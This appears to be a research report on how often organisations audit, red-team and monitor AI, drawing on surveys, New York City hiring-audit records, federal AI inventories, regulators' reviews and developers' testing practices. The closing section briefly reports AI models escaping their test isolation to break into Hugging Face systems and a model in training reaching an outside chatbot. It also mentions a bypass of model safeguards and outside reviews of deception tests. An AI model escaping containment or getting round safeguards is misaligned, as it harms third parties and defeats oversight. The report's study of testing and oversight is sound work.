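In 2025, 71% of the organisations said they were actively mitigating the risk of inaccuracy, up 16 points in a year, and 22% said they were doing so for equity and fairness, down from 29%. Mitigation could mean anything from a full audit to a warning under the chatbot's text box, so neither figure shows how many ran audits. The fall in the fairness figure does suggest that checks like the lender's comparison of approval rates are not becoming more common.

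Internal audit and ethics, which the survey combines into one category, had primary responsibility for AI governance in 5% of organisations. Auditors who ran AI governance couldn't audit it independently, so this low figure doesn't mean that audits are rare.

None of these surveys asked internal audit departments how many AI models they had audited in the past year, which would answer the question. The surveys of heads of internal audit described earlier don't give that number either.

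### The main surveys side by side

The last column shows the most that a positive answer can establish.

| Who asked | Who answered | What they reported | Result | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI and McKinsey, 2025 | Business leaders outside China | Having no responsible AI policy | 11% | 89% may have a policy |
| IANS and Artico, 2026 | 113 security chiefs | Having a stand-alone AI policy | 66% | A policy exists |
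| Same | Same | Not yet having tested AI adversarially | 71% | Up to 29% have tested at least once |
| Same | Same | Using AI-specific red-teaming | 16% | In use, frequency unknown |
| Same | Same | Periodically auditing or recertifying the AI inventory | 23% | Repeated, interval unknown |
| Pentera, December 2025 | 300 executives at large US companies | Including AI in adversarial testing | 52% | In scope, frequency unknown |
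| SandboxAQ, undated | 102 security leaders, US and EU | Having done a full AI security assessment | 28% | Done at least once |
| Kiteworks, undated | 225 leaders, perhaps 19 in education | Having red-teamed AI, education only | 6% | Done at least once |
| American Hospital Association, 2024 | 1,587 US hospitals using predictive AI | Evaluating or monitoring all or most models after launch | 58% | Done, frequency unknown |
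| Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 2024 | 118 UK financial firms | Using accuracy or similar measures to monitor models | 88% of AI users | Measures in use |

None of these questions covers how often organisations red-team their AI or how often internal auditors examine a live model, so the answers don't support any claim that a certain percentage of organisations "regularly" red-team their AI.

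### Which organisations the percentages describe

Most of these respondents work for organisations that can afford a security chief. The official British figures cited at the beginning describe a very different group. They show that 35% of businesses with 10 or more employees use AI, and that only 10% of that 35% use it extensively.

The estimated share of businesses that test their AI adversarially can change tenfold depending on which ones the 29% from IANS applies to. If it applied to every British business of that size that uses AI, about 10% of all businesses of that size (0.35 × 0.29) would have tested. If it applied only to the extensive users, and nobody else had tested, the share would be about 1% (0.35 × 0.10 × 0.29). Both estimates are well below 29%, and even 1% could be too high, because the IANS rate comes from organisations that are probably larger and better staffed.

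For a customer, the share of customers who deal with a tested system might be a more useful figure than the share of organisations that test. None of the surveys measures it, but it could be much higher, because large organisations serve more people and, at least among hospitals, test more than small ones.

Survey respondents may also not know whether their own organisation tests its AI. In Pentera's survey, 66% of executives said they had limited visibility of the AI in use at their company, and none claimed full visibility. A security chief who says that the company tests its AI can only be talking about the AI that the security team has found. Conversely, a data science team may test its own models thoroughly without the security chief hearing about it. Surveys of security staff would then underestimate how many organisations validate their models. This is probably less of a problem for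 red-teaming, which security teams are more likely to run themselves.

Surveys differ widely on how many organisations have had an AI incident. Only 8% of organisations in the Stanford HAI survey said they had experienced one in 2025. A Kiteworks survey found that 80% had at least one "security or AI-related" incident in the past year, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Kiteworks Survey Finds Widespread AI Governance and Data Security Gaps* (2026). Under Kiteworks' wording, a stolen laptop could count. Stanford HAI cites a definition that requires harm, such as injury, damage to property or a breach of someone's rights, so an employee pasting a customer's details into a chatbot might not count. Quoting both figures as "AI incidents" would suggest a tenfold increase that may not have happened.

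### Confidence and audit results

Some surveys ask executives how confident they are rather than what they do. In Pentera's survey, only 1% chose the answer that they were very confident they could defend their AI and that their company was "well-prepared and tested". Another 78% were somewhat confident and 21% were not very confident. These results could be accurately reported as 99% of executives lacking strong confidence or as 79% being at least somewhat confident.

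The same problem affects a figure of 78% from the accounting firm Grant Thornton, which is the share of respondents who lacked strong confidence and can include people with moderate confidence. The 27% from Schellman, which assesses companies' compliance, is based on how mature organisations consider themselves to be. Neither figure is an audit failure rate, which would require auditing a group of organisations against the same criteria and counting how many fell short. Both firms also sell assurance services, so they stand to gain when customers doubt their own readiness.

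Companies' confidence is only loosely related to whether they test. Half of the companies in Pentera's survey said they included AI in their adversarial testing, but almost none were very confident. A good test often reveals problems the company didn't know about, so a company that has never tested may feel more secure than one that has just read its red team's report.

Pentera found that 80% of companies that ran penetration tests every quarter were at least somewhat confident in their AI security, compared with 71% of those that tested every year. Pentera presents this as evidence that testing builds confidence, but companies that test every quarter may also have bigger budgets and more staff, which would make their executives more confident anyway. The question was about penetration tests in general, so the result isn't evidence that quarterly tests of AI had any effect.

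Auditors show a similar gap between confidence and action. Only 28% of internal audit leaders in the survey felt confident about auditing AI risks, but the survey doesn't show how many of the other 72% had audited a model anyway. An auditor who recalculates the default rates helps the lender more than one who hasn't started, regardless of how confident either feels.

### A range for each practice

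The ranges below come from the survey results and include their margins of error and some allowance for differences in wording. They describe what organisations report about themselves, and each applies only to the group named.

| Practice | Range | Group it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Has an AI policy | 65% to 90% | Mostly larger organisations using AI |
| Has tested its AI adversarially at least once | 20% to 50% | Organisations with a senior security executive |
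| Uses AI-specific red-teaming | 10% to 25% | The same |
| Red-teams AI on a fixed schedule | Probably below 25%, with no known minimum | The same |
| Evaluates or monitors all or most predictive models after launch | 55% to 75% | US hospitals that use such models |
| Rechecks its AI inventory, or has done a full AI security assessment | 15% to 35% | Organisations with a senior security executive |
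| Has its internal auditors examine live models regularly | No defensible figure | None |

The range for having tested at least once is wide because IANS and Pentera report different figures. The lower half of the range is more believable for tests that try to manipulate a model, and the upper half for security tests that merely include AI. The upper limit for scheduled red-teaming comes from the row above it, because organisations that red-team on a schedule are a subset of those that red-team at all.

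The true figure for hospitals would be 75% only if every "don't know" meant yes, so it is more likely to be near 55%. It could be even lower if hospitals that check less were also less likely to reply.

None of these surveys measures how many organisations audit their AI models internally. The inventory and assessment row comes closest, but an organisation can review its list of AI tools every quarter without anyone independent examining a model. A survey can also miss audits that do happen, for example if a bank's auditors examine its credit model every year but its security chief, answering a survey about chatbots, reports no AI testing.

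## What records show about actual practice

Some records depend less than surveys do on what organisations say about themselves. New York City requires employers to publish audits of their hiring software, US federal agencies have to list their AI systems and safeguards, and financial regulators can ask to read a firm's internal files. Most of these records concern checks other than internal audits and red-teaming, but they show how often organisations carry out required checks, and sometimes whether they fix the problems they find.

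### What New York City's yearly audit contains

Suppose the lender has an office in New York and uses software to score people who apply for jobs there. Under Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, the lender can't use the software if its last bias audit is more than a year old. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out what the audit must cover. The auditor calculates the share of each group that the software selects or, if it gives scores, the share scoring above the median. The auditor then calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations such as Hispanic women, and states how many people the figures omit because their sex or race is unknown.

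The auditor can't work for the employer or the software's vendor, so the lender's internal auditors wouldn't qualify. The law therefore provides evidence about how many companies obtain and publish outside audits, not how many conduct internal ones.

The law sets no pass mark. In one of the department's own examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" puts 25% of Asian women above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men, an impact ratio of 0.33. Under this law, the employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

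Comparing groups at the median can also miss a gap at the cutoff actually used to select applicants. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply to the lender, and half of each group score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the lender interviews only the top 10% of applicants, it might interview 14% of the men and 6% of the women, a ratio of 0.43.

### How many employers posted an audit

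In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for these audits, spending up to half an hour on each. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that they found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must also give applicants. Of the 267 employers with job openings in New York, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

That doesn't mean the other 95% were breaking the law. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for finding nothing, and several are lawful:

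| Possible explanation | Would it break the law? |
|---|---|
| The employer doesn't use such a tool | No |
| It uses one but hasn't heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using a tool that the law covers |
| It had an audit but chose not to publish it | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
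| It sent applicants the notice by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Probably, since the summary must be "clear and conspicuous" |

The decision about whether the law covers an employer's software matters most. The law applies only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. If the lender gives the software's score 40% of the weight, an interview 45% and references 15%, it needs no audit, but it would need one if the score counted for 45% and the interview for 40%. Applicants can't see these weights, and neither could the students. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that don't, which Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

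The researchers also had Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, email the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but, to comply with the law, not for New York jobs. Outsiders can't tell an employer like that from one that ignores the law.

Of the 26 employers that replied, two supplied audits that the students had missed. If the same share of the other 365 employers had audits that nobody found, there would be about 28 more, raising the total from 18 to 46. The true number is probably lower, because employers with an audit had more reason to reply. The sample also consists mainly of employers that hire Cornell graduates.

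### What the posted audits contained

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for more than a year and had found 44 reports containing 116 audits by early November 2024. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, although more than 98% of those companies reportedly use software to track job applicants. Much of that software may do too little to fall under the law, so the gap doesn't show how many companies are evading it.

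Their search also offers rare evidence of whether companies repeat a yearly check. Of the 25 reports they found from 2023, 13 were followed by a new one in 2024. The other 12 employers didn't necessarily break the rule, since some may have stopped using the tool, and an audit from December 2023 wasn't yet due for renewal when the search ended. Some employers replaced the old report at the same web address, so only people who had saved a copy could compare the two. Some of the 2024 audits also appeared to use data from the same period as the previous year's.

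Three-quarters of the reports used data from real applicants, and 16% used invented "test data", which the city allows when there is too little real data. One auditor created the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random numbers favour no group except by chance, so that audit could hardly have detected bias in the tool.

Missing information caused a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could move an impact ratio by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group, and that the software either rejected or selected every one of them. The city's own example of an audit shows the effect. It has 390 Black applicants, of whom the software selects 170, and 797 white applicants, of whom it selects 412, so the impact ratio is 0.84. Another 250 applicants are of unknown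 sex or race. If all 250 were Black, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27:

- If the software rejected them all: (170 ÷ 640) ÷ (412 ÷ 797) = 0.51
- If it selected them all: (420 ÷ 640) ÷ (412 ÷ 797) = 1.27

Under this assumption, which Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge is extreme, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The share dropped to 28% when they assumed instead that the applicants whose group was unknown were divided among the groups in the same proportions as everyone else.

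The two studies differ on how often published results looked bad, in large part because they counted different things. Wright and colleagues counted ratios and found nine of 386 below 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues counted audits and found that 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. An audit can contain 20 or more ratios, so a small share of low ratios can affect a large share of audits. The later study also included many more audits.

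### How the city checked compliance

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the city's department reviewed 32 published audits and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

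Several of the 17 problems could belong to one employer, and the department hasn't confirmed them. But the department found only one problem where another reviewer found 17, so it either used much looser criteria or didn't look hard. According to DLA Piper, it hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help.

The review also couldn't identify companies that should have posted an audit but hadn't. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies reviewed came from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union that identified employers with published audits.

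The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly and to monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. It declined to investigate all the potential violations, to set up a process for finding others without a complaint, or to research why it received so few complaints. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which produced about a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' sample and would gain from stricter enforcement. However, their account agrees with DLA Piper's on the main findings.

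### Four state agencies

The most direct record of whether organisations regularly audit their own AI covers only four New York State agencies: the Office for the Aging and the departments of corrections, motor vehicles and transportation. The State Comptroller audited them for the period from January 2019 to November 2024, according to Government Technology. None of the four had regularly audited its AI systems for accuracy, bias or reliability, as *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight* reports. The article was published by BABL AI, which sells such audits.

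Four agencies are too few for a general estimate. Even if a third of all agencies regularly audited their AI, a random sample of four would have about a 20% chance of including none that did ((⅔)⁴). Still, the auditors looked for evidence of the practice rather than relying on an executive's survey answer.

### What US federal agencies recorded

Federal agencies publish inventories of their AI. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget sent all executive agencies a memorandum that encouraged them to adopt AI but required minimum safeguards for "high-impact" uses. A use is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, binding or otherwise significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place or stop the use.

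The required safeguards include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring for harm, staff training and a way to appeal. They don't explicitly include red-teaming, although testing could involve it.

The 2025 inventories contained 445 high-impact uses, of which 215 belonged to the Department of Veterans Affairs, according to Government Executive (2026). AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* sorts the agencies' answers into common categories:

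| Safeguard | Established | In progress | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | 45 | 82 | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | 318 |
| Ongoing monitoring | 40 | 87 | 318 |

Agencies recorded completed testing for 10% of their high-impact uses and a completed independent review for 8%. Among the 127 uses for which they gave any answer about these two safeguards, the shares were 35% for testing and 29% for review.

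Agencies may have tested some of the 318 uses with blank entries. Veterans Affairs added the relevant fields to its inventory only in April, so its 215 uses probably account for about two-thirds of the blanks. Many of those uses weren't live, and when the department filled in the fields, it did so for 90 deployed high-impact uses. The 10% is best treated as the share with testing on record before the deadline, and agencies had probably tested a larger share.

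Some uses with unfinished assessments were already affecting people. In January, FedScoop reported that immigration officers were using Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from photographs, although its impact assessment was incomplete. The FBI hadn't completed the required impact assessment for any of its nine high-impact uses, according to MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025*.

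### Whether agencies met the April deadline

Some federal agencies met the AI risk management deadline, but several large departments published nothing to show that they had. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop reporters contacted 28 agencies and compared their replies with the agencies' AI inventories.

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
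| Labor | Said all safeguards were in place; listed one high-impact use |
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the fields for 90 live uses; withdrew or retired four others |
| State | Gave no information about appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but listed monitoring as in progress and independent review as incomplete |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Had not met all the requirements for its one live high-impact use |
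| Energy | Reclassified both of its live high-impact uses as not high-impact |
| Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | Posted no updated inventory |

NASA's case shows why it helps to have both a statement and a record. A survey would have counted its spokesperson's answer as a yes, but the inventory showed that two of the safeguards were unfinished.

Agencies could also ask their chief AI officer to waive a safeguard that would seriously impede their work. FedScoop found hardly any waivers. In the clearest example, the Energy Department waived independent review of a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, even though it had classified the tool as not high-impact, which meant the review wasn't required. Few waivers might mean that agencies were complying, but an agency also doesn't need a waiver if it reclassifies a system as not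 high-impact.

The Department of Homeland Security posted its update in July, more than three months late. It has over 50 high-impact uses in various stages, and it had generally filled in the safeguards. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compares the new version with January's and describes several changes that left less information than before:

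- Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity check for travellers, gave no reason, and erased the safeguard entries it had already completed.
- Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved a licence-plate reader back to "pilot", a stage with looser rules, although the tool had been operating since September 2025. It also deleted the safeguard entries, all of which had read "in progress".
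- The same agency retired a tool that had scored people from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. It had used the tool since 2019.

Some changes were improvements. The Transportation Security Administration reclassified one screening tool as high-impact and added details of its safeguards. But people outside the department could have spotted the deletions only if they had a copy of the January version.

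Agencies write their own inventories, and an entry that reads "testing established" doesn't include the test itself. An entry is still better evidence than a survey answer because it identifies a particular system, and reporters, auditors or Congress can ask the agency for proof.

### What regulators found in firms' files

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission went further than a survey by asking 23 banks, lenders, insurers and financial advisers for details of each AI use and for their policies and procedures. Its report, *Beware the gap* (2024), covers 624 uses that were live or in development in December 2023, so it describes an earlier generation of systems.

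One of its cases closely resembles the lender's credit model. A firm used a model to predict whether applicants would default, and the score could lead to a refusal or a smaller loan. About ten months after launch, a senior committee received an internal report that described the model as a "black box". According to the report, the developers had had only "limited understanding" of the outside platform they used, important documentation was missing and there was no proper monitoring. The firm kept using the model for several more months, then replaced it with a simpler one.

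An executive at that firm could have truthfully said in a survey that it had reviewed its credit model. The review worked, in that it found serious faults and its findings reached people who could act on them. But the survey would not have recorded the ten months before the report or the months of lending decisions after it.

Most of the 23 firms monitored their models, but practices varied widely. A few tested their models only before and during launch, and afterwards reviewed them only when something triggered a review. Very few raised the risk of bias unprompted or said that they actively tested for it. ASIC describes one firm whose outside vendor recalibrated its credit model's scores, and the firm noted that "time did not allow for thorough testing". Another firm with a credit model noticed unexpected scores during its weekly monitoring, traced the cause and found that no customers had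 suffered.

ASIC didn't test the models itself, and it relied on the firms for the documents and the list of uses. Its report shows that policies at 11 of the 23 firms didn't mention fairness, but it can't show whether those firms' models were unfair.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore's *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024) draws on a review of selected banks in mid-2024, and covers inventories, validation, monitoring and AI from outside suppliers. The testing it describes includes stress tests, fairness assessments and simulated attacks, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted MAS artificial intelligence model risk management observations for financial institutions*. Clifford Chance's *Good Practices for AI Model Risk Management for Singapore Financial Institutions* (2025) explains that the regulator set out the good practices it had seen. These are useful examples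 for other banks, but they can't show how common the practices are, even among Singapore's banks, because they are a collection of good practices from selected banks.

The most recent review is by Australia's prudential regulator, APRA, which examined AI at banks, insurers and pension funds in late 2025. On 30 April 2026 it warned that their governance, risk management and assurance weren't keeping pace with their use of AI. Boards were keen on the benefits but relied too heavily on vendors' presentations and summaries, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *APRA calls for a step change in AI related risk management and governance* (2026).

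APRA also doubts that periodic audits are enough. According to Clayton Utz's *APRA's AI letter*, another law firm's summary, the regulator wants firms to continuously validate and monitor systems that adapt or give varying answers, and wants internal auditors to gain the technical skill to assess them. This is consistent with the weak confidence heads of internal audit reported in surveys. The summaries do not count the firms that fell short, so APRA's review supports a judgement about the industry but not a percentage.

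### What companies disclose

Researchers can study many more companies by relying on what those companies publish. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026) covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors and combines public disclosures with some companies' answers to a questionnaire, according to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*.

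Digital Watch's *Responsible AI gaps highlighted in UNESCO and Thomson Reuters Foundation report* states that 44% of companies had an AI strategy but only 10% had publicly committed to an AI governance framework. According to Thomson Reuters, 72% of companies "conduct no AI impact assessments" and fewer than one in ten assess ethics or human rights.

The researchers found some sign of impact assessments at 28% of companies. The other 72% should be described as companies where they found no sign, because they can't know whether a company carries out assessments if it has published nothing about them and hasn't answered the questionnaire. The lender, for example, might assess every new model and never mention it in public, since few investors or customers would ask.

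Public disclosures can also overstate what companies do. A company may publish a page about responsible AI and do little else, and nobody has checked the 28% against internal files. In the Stanford HAI survey, only 11% of organisations said they had no responsible AI policy. Compared with that result, the disclosures suggest that far more companies claim good practice in private answers than describe it in public, but the samples and questions differ too much to measure the gap.

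None of these headline figures covers internal audits or red-teaming.

### Whether anyone fixes the problems

The best-known evidence that audits can lead to repairs comes from tests of software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. In 2018, outside researchers published an audit naming IBM, Microsoft and Face++, whose products made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the three products and found that their error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't named, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group.

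Publicity may not explain the whole difference. The researchers hadn't tested Amazon and Kairos the first time, so those companies might have been improving too, and with only five companies, one or two unusual cases could create the pattern. The three named companies also knew what kind of test to expect. Even so, such large improvements in about a year are hard to explain if the audit had no effect. An internal audit doesn't create the same public pressure, because customers and competitors never see it.

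Records from security testing are more recent and less encouraging. Cobalt, a company that sells penetration tests, publishes figures on what its testers find and what customers fix. As of its 2026 report, customers had fixed 38% of the high-risk problems in systems built on language models, the lowest rate for any kind of application it tests, according to Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*. High-risk problems made up 32% of findings in these systems, compared with 12% across all its tests. At these rates, about 20 of every 100 findings in these systems would be high-risk problems that customers leave open.

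*AI flaws & supply-chain risks top new pentesting report* (Lagonsin, 2026) says the test data come from more than 2,700 organisations. That total covers every kind of test, so the AI figures come from fewer organisations. Cobalt benefits if readers find the results alarming, and it sometimes rounds in that direction. For example, its *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026) gives the unfixed share as "2 out of 3", although 62% is closer to three out of five.

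The year before, the share fixed was 21%, according to Business Wire's *Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities*. The rise to 38% may be a real improvement, or Cobalt may have tested different customers and systems. In the same 2025 report, 95% of firms said they had penetration-tested their generative AI applications in the past year. Even if that figure were right, it would be weak evidence of safety, because customers had left about four in five of the serious faults unfixed.

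A finding may remain open for innocent reasons. The customer may be unable to repair a fault in the vendor's language model, may have switched off the affected feature without telling the testers, or may have received the report only last week. Cobalt's customers have at least paid for a test, so organisations in general may fix a smaller share of their faults, if only because many haven't found them. The lender can keep its own records unambiguous by marking each finding as fixed and retested, switched off, accepted by a named manager, or still open.

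### Why practice falls short

Vague rules about scope are the most forgivable cause of gaps in the record. Whether New York's hiring law applies depends on how much weight an employer gives a score, and employers' lawyers can honestly disagree about that. Wright and colleagues found an employer that posted an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that the law didn't cover its tool. New York State's Office for the Aging wasn't sure whether the state's AI policy applied to a companion device for older people. Misreading a rule in good faith leaves the same gap as deliberately avoiding it.

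An organisation's classification of its own system deserves more doubt when the organisation benefits from the result. New York's motor vehicles department exempted its facial recognition system from its own AI review, although the state's guidelines define such systems as AI. The Energy Department's downgrading of Microsoft's Copilot assistant and a tool for building similar assistants is easier to defend, because an assistant that drafts documents may well not be a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights. Homeland Security downgraded a visa database and explained in writing that officers use it only as an advanced search tool. Recording the reason lets outsiders examine it. If the lender decides that its assistant is low-risk, it should record why, and reconsider when it adds the payment tool.

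Some AI systems escape checks because they are missing from their organisation's inventory. The Government Accountability Office found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 agencies' AI inventories for 2022. Two agencies had listed items that were not AI. Homeland Security's translation tool for immigration interviews was in use from June 2025, but the public inventory didn't show it as in use until July 2026. New York City relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools, according to City & State New York (2026). The people who fill in these inventories may be busy, and a yearly inventory is out of date for most of the year. A lender's auditors can check its invoices for systems missing from its inventory.

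Vendors' secrecy limits what organisations can check, even when they want to. Most employers in New York lease their hiring software, and Wright and colleagues point out that neither the employer nor its auditor can usually inspect the model or its training data. ASIC found that many financial firms relied heavily on outside models, and that not all of these firms had suitable arrangements for managing the risks. Vendors have legitimate secrets to protect, and a small customer can't force them to share, but customers don't always ask. Lagonsin reports that 86% of organisations in Cobalt's survey use vendors' tools without proof of security testing, although 75% rank third-party software as a top risk.

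Deadlines have mixed effects. BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024* reports that agencies obtained year-long extensions for 206 AI uses under an earlier set of federal rules, partly because they found independent evaluations and impact assessments difficult. A firm deadline prevents such extensions, but it also gives agencies a reason to relabel a live tool as a pilot. Withdrawing a tool can also show that the deadline worked, since the rule required agencies to stop any use that didn't comply. The four uses that Veterans Affairs withdrew or retired may be examples.

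Some organisations also fear creating evidence against themselves. Wright and colleagues cite interviews with audit firms whose clients paid for a New York audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that had shown impact ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer may have stopped using the tool, but it didn't answer the researchers' questions. Publishing a low ratio could help an applicant sue, and Wright and colleagues think some lawyers may advise that breaking the city's law is the smaller risk.

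The advice can make financial sense when enforcement is weak. The city's maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. If the lender's lawyers estimate a 1% chance of being fined and a 5% chance that publishing a low ratio leads to a $2 million lawsuit, staying silent costs an average of $5,475 a year and publishing costs $100,000. If the chance of a fine rose to 20%, silence would cost $109,500, slightly more than publishing. These probabilities are invented, and the comparison leaves out the lender's duty to obey the law. A legislature could also change the result by limiting how plaintiffs can use a published audit, though that would disadvantage applicants with a good case.

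For now the chance of a fine seems low. The city's department told the Comptroller that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited, and that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring software, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Applicants also can't easily complain about a tool they don't know an employer is using.

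## How AI developers test models they have released

If the developer of a language model misses a fault, every company that uses the model gets it at once. But the developer also sees far more conversations than any one customer. If a model fails in one conversation in a million, a lender whose assistant handles 50,000 conversations a month would see the failure about once every 20 months, while a developer handling 50 million would see it about 50 times a month, if anyone recognised it. Developers are therefore better placed than their customers to find rare faults in the model itself.

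### Tests before release

Anthropic and OpenAI do much of their formal testing before releasing a model and publish the results in a "system card". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, covers whether the model could help someone make a weapon or attack computers, how it handles requests that touch on Anthropic's usage policy, and whether it might act against its developers' intentions.

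Anthropic sells the same model in two forms: Fable 5.1, which is for general use, and Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards and is mostly limited to vetted customers. Anthropic ran its standard safety tests on Mythos 5.1, so the results may not match what a Fable customer sees. Mythos 5.1 did better than the previous version on some tests and worse on others, so a newer model isn't necessarily safer in every respect.

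OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by OpenAI's own staff, and release. A model must pass a safety review before each move, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document. Before release, OpenAI runs further safety tests, and for its most advanced models it also repeats automated attacks and publishes a system card. Outsiders test the most capable models. OpenAI also reviews the warnings its monitoring raised while staff were using the model. Staff use is a more realistic trial than a laboratory test, although few employees try to misuse a model as a fraudster would.

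Testing can itself do damage. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models' hacking abilities with some safeguards reduced. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says it has since tightened its requirements for training, testing and release.

### Tests and monitoring after release

A developer that says it tests every version usually means that it tests each new version before release. Those tests don't necessarily cover the older model that customers are still using. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, ten weeks after the card for version 5.1. At that pace, a lender that red-teams its assistant once a year could see five new versions released between exercises.

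For models already on sale, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* provides for "lighter-touch" tests "from time to time". An updated model, or a reason to think that the risks have changed, may trigger one. Every six months, OpenAI also decides whether to update its safety report on its most capable models. It doesn't consider an update necessary if:

- the model's abilities haven't materially changed since the last update,
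- a more capable model is due in less than a month, or
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice.

The first exception is the most questionable, because an unchanged model can become more dangerous as people find better ways to draw out its abilities. OpenAI accepts that, for this reason, one round of testing shows only the minimum a model can do. However, its separate trigger for changed risks could still lead to a new test.

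Monitoring is the main check on the live product. OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to look for misbehaviour by its models and for users involved in cyberattacks, biological weapons or copying its models. It can combine evidence from several accounts, which a single deployer can't do. For some risks, such as campaigns to manipulate public opinion, OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. However, monitoring takes a lot of computing power. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

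A problem can also continue for hours after it is detected. In September, OpenAI's monitoring detected within 15 minutes that a model in training had reached an outside chatbot, and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work wasn't halted for another two and a half hours. The model was unreleased, but a deployer could reasonably ask its vendor how long it takes to detect a fault and how long it then takes to act.

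Outsiders also find faults after release. A way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 led to US export controls, and the models returned to the market in July 2026. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new filter blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. This is evidence that the filter fixed this flaw, but it does not show how well the models resist other attacks.

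When Google launched its AI bug bounty in October 2025, it offered up to $30,000 for security problems, such as an attack that makes a product leak private data. It asked people to report harmful replies through its ordinary feedback channels instead. A bounty like this might uncover a fault in a connected tool, but it doesn't pay people to find bad advice about missed payments.

### What outside testers can see and publish

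METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI gave it access to the final model, a version without the usual guardrails, and the model's raw written reasoning. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR disclosed these terms, but readers cannot tell whether OpenAI removed anything.

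METR has also tried something closer to a scheduled audit. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined whole companies instead of single models. Each company supplied its most capable internal models and private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company is releasing anything. The companies again approved which private information METR could publish.

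On 16 November, OpenAI announced that four organisations would work inside the company as "embedded assessors". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of its own work:

- Transluce's staff have six weeks from early December to review some of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour.
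- OpenAI approves the individual assessors and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
- OpenAI provides computing power and workspace but pays no fee.
- OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use.
- A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full findings.

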